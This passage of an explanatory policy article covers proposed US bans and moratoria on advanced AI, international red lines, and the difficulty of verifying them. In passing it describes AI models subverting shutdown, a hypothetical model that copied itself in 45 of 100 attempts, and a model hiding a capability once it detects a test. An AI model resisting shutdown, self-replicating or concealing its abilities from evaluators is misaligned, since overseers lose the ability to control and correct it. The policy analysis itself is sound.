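Developers would then need the department's permission to work on advanced AI. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that they would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The secretary could also adjust the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changed. These requirements are nearly the opposite of the administration's voluntary approach.

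The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle, which should include models used only within a company. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and the summary gives "subverting shutdown commands" as an example. The bill would therefore cover unreleased models that resist shutdown, which several other proposals don't.

Individuals who violated the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company. Wilkins also reports that individuals could be banned from working in the industry for up to 10 years.

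The two bills, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, are both in committee, according to Landes. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants the pause and the ban at the top of her party's agenda when it takes control of Congress in January. Landes points out that Democrats may not unite behind 20-year prison terms, and that the bill would still face procedural hurdles in the Senate even with a Democratic majority. President Trump could also veto the bill. He has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reports.

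### Moratoria on data centres and on AI that builds AI

Sanders had already introduced a bill for a different moratorium, S. 4214, in the U.S. Congress in March 2026. It would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed legislation to protect the public from AI's dangers. House members introduced a bill with the same aim in June, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). These bills would limit the computing power available for AI in general, but companies could still train dangerous models in existing data centres.

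A moratorium on AI that builds AI would target a more specific danger, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human input. People may then lose track of what each new system can do. PulseAugur's *Lawmakers eye regulation for AI-building-AI systems*, an automated summary of a Forbes column by Lance Eliot, describes policymakers as exploring legislation and some people as wanting a global pause. It gives no bill number, sponsor or definition. Such a ban would be hard to define because programmers already use AI to write and test much of the software that goes into new models. Banning all AI assistance would stop ordinary engineering, but if the ban covered only development with no human involved, companies could easily avoid it by having an employee approve each step.

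Representative Brad Sherman took a much milder approach in June. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) states that the government should work with AI companies on research into controlling AI systems' ability to develop self-preservation, self-replication or goals of their own. The amendment names the dangers more directly than most laws do, but it is a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that would bind nobody even if Congress adopted it.

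### International red lines

A red line is a limit that no developer or government may cross, whatever the benefits. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, issued a statement in Beijing that proposed several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

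The Global Call for AI Red Lines, released in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 200 public figures and over 70 organizations signed it. The organizers' examples include bans on autonomous self-replication and on systems that cannot be terminated immediately if people lose meaningful control of them.

Neither document has any legal effect, since the signatories cannot bind their governments. A company does not break the law merely by crossing one of the red lines, and it has no legal duty under either document even if its employees signed. The texts could still influence a future treaty or a regulator's view of what a careful developer would do.

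More recent appeals focus on the speed of development. Perez notes that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior scientists at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked for the ability to slow development, which is easier for a company to support than a duty to slow it.

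### Measuring a capability before it exists

A ban on development should take effect before the forbidden system exists, because afterwards someone may steal it, copy it or fail to contain it. But nobody can test a model before training it, and developers cannot reliably predict which abilities a training run will produce.

Heron, the hypothetical model that copied itself in 45 of 100 attempts, would probably have crossed the Beijing scientists' red line. Its developer learned this only by testing the model after building it. A regulator could then order the company to delete Heron or remove the capability under supervision, as Sanders and Casar propose. Confirming the removal would be hard, because a model that detects a test can hide the capability.

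The words "able to" in the Beijing statement are also ambiguous. Heron may be able to copy itself with an open internet connection but not inside a well-guarded computer. If the red line depends on where the model runs, a developer can comply by improving its security, but if it depends only on what the model could do with the right tools, Heron would be forbidden however well the company guarded it.

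A computing threshold avoids these problems, because a company can calculate the number of operations before training begins. But it is an inaccurate measure of danger. The pause at 10^25 operations would stop a large model that only predicts the weather, but would allow a smaller, more efficient one that could break into computer networks. Supporters can reply that speed limits also slow some drivers who would have been safe, and that a simple rule is worth some unfairness when the possible accident is severe.

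The permanent ban has no such simple measure. Landes warns that its definition of superintelligence has to survive constitutional scrutiny. The prison terms make this more pressing, because US courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. An engineer who can check whether her training run exceeds 10^25 operations still cannot know whether the finished model will exceed human ability in most domains, or how a court would count the domains.

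### Verifying a ban across borders

Critics argue that a pause without a parallel international agreement would give adversaries an advantage and leave the underlying risk in place. This is a strong objection to a permanent American ban, since a superintelligence that escaped control in another country would endanger Americans too. Sanders and Casar accept that the ban must extend to other countries, and their bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, and to use export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere.

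LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes Amodei's proposal for a narrower deal. The deal would ban certain dangerous uses, require tests before release and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He would combine it with export controls on chips and tighter security at American companies. The combination gives China a reason to negotiate, but China may also see the controls as evidence that the United States only wants to stay ahead.

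The agreements would differ greatly in how easy they are to verify:

| Restriction | What inspectors would have to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No new data centres | Whether anyone is building one | Existing data centres can still train models |
| No training above 10^25 operations | How much computing a training run used | A developer can divide the work between sites |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | How much of a company's research its AI does | Requires access to daily research, and an agreed measure |
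| No self-replicating models | What a model could do with suitable tools | The model may hide its ability, and the weights fit on portable storage |
| No superintelligence | Whether a model exceeds people in most domains | No accepted test |

Nuclear agreements mostly limit things that inspectors can count or detect, such as missiles and test explosions. Satellites can also spot a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. An inspector would need access to the computers and the company's records, which is why the Sanders-Casar bill demands complete access from American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI worried in October that even evaluators working with their consent might carry trade secrets to rivals, and they would probably find Chinese inspectors much harder to accept.

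Supporters' partial answer is that a government that believes superintelligence would escape its control has a reason not to build one even if no one is watching, so the agreement would not depend entirely on inspections. But this works only if the governments on both sides believe they would lose control. A government that expects to keep control would see an opportunity to pull ahead of a rival that had stopped.

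### What a ban would cost

The abilities that make a model dangerous often make it useful too. Perez describes Anthropic's Mythos-class model as valuable to network defenders and drug developers, and dangerous in the wrong hands for the same reasons. A long pause in development could delay medicines as well as weapons. It would also leave defenders without stronger models while criminals continued to use the existing ones.

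Trump argues that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". This is more plausible for a permanent ban than for a pause, because companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause if the rules allowed it. But investors who had paid for a new generation of models would still lose a great deal of money.

Supporters think these losses are small compared with the danger. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said in a statement that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to AP's report in the Los Angeles Times. If he is right, a few years' delay in new medicines is reasonable. Even someone who put the probability at 5% might accept a delay, since people can resume development later but cannot undo an extinction. The argument depends on whether the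 delay would reduce the danger, which in turn depends on what other countries do and what researchers accomplish in the meantime.

In June, Anthropic also argued that having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development would be good for the world because it would let society and alignment research keep up, Scientific American reported. Some alignment research needs advanced models, so a pause that stopped their development altogether could slow the work it was meant to help. An exception for safety research would reduce this risk, but a company could then describe almost any training run as research.

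The public is more receptive to a pause than Congress has been. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which half of US adults said AI development should be paused. But people who support a pause may not support a permanent ban, which would also give up whatever benefits a safe superintelligence might bring.

A statement that Hinton, Bengio and many others signed in October 2025 calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely and controllably. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, Congress would have to pass a new law to lift its ban, even if scientists had reached that consensus. This would make it harder for companies to lobby a regulator into declaring the problem solved, but it could also keep the ban in place long after the reasons for it had gone.
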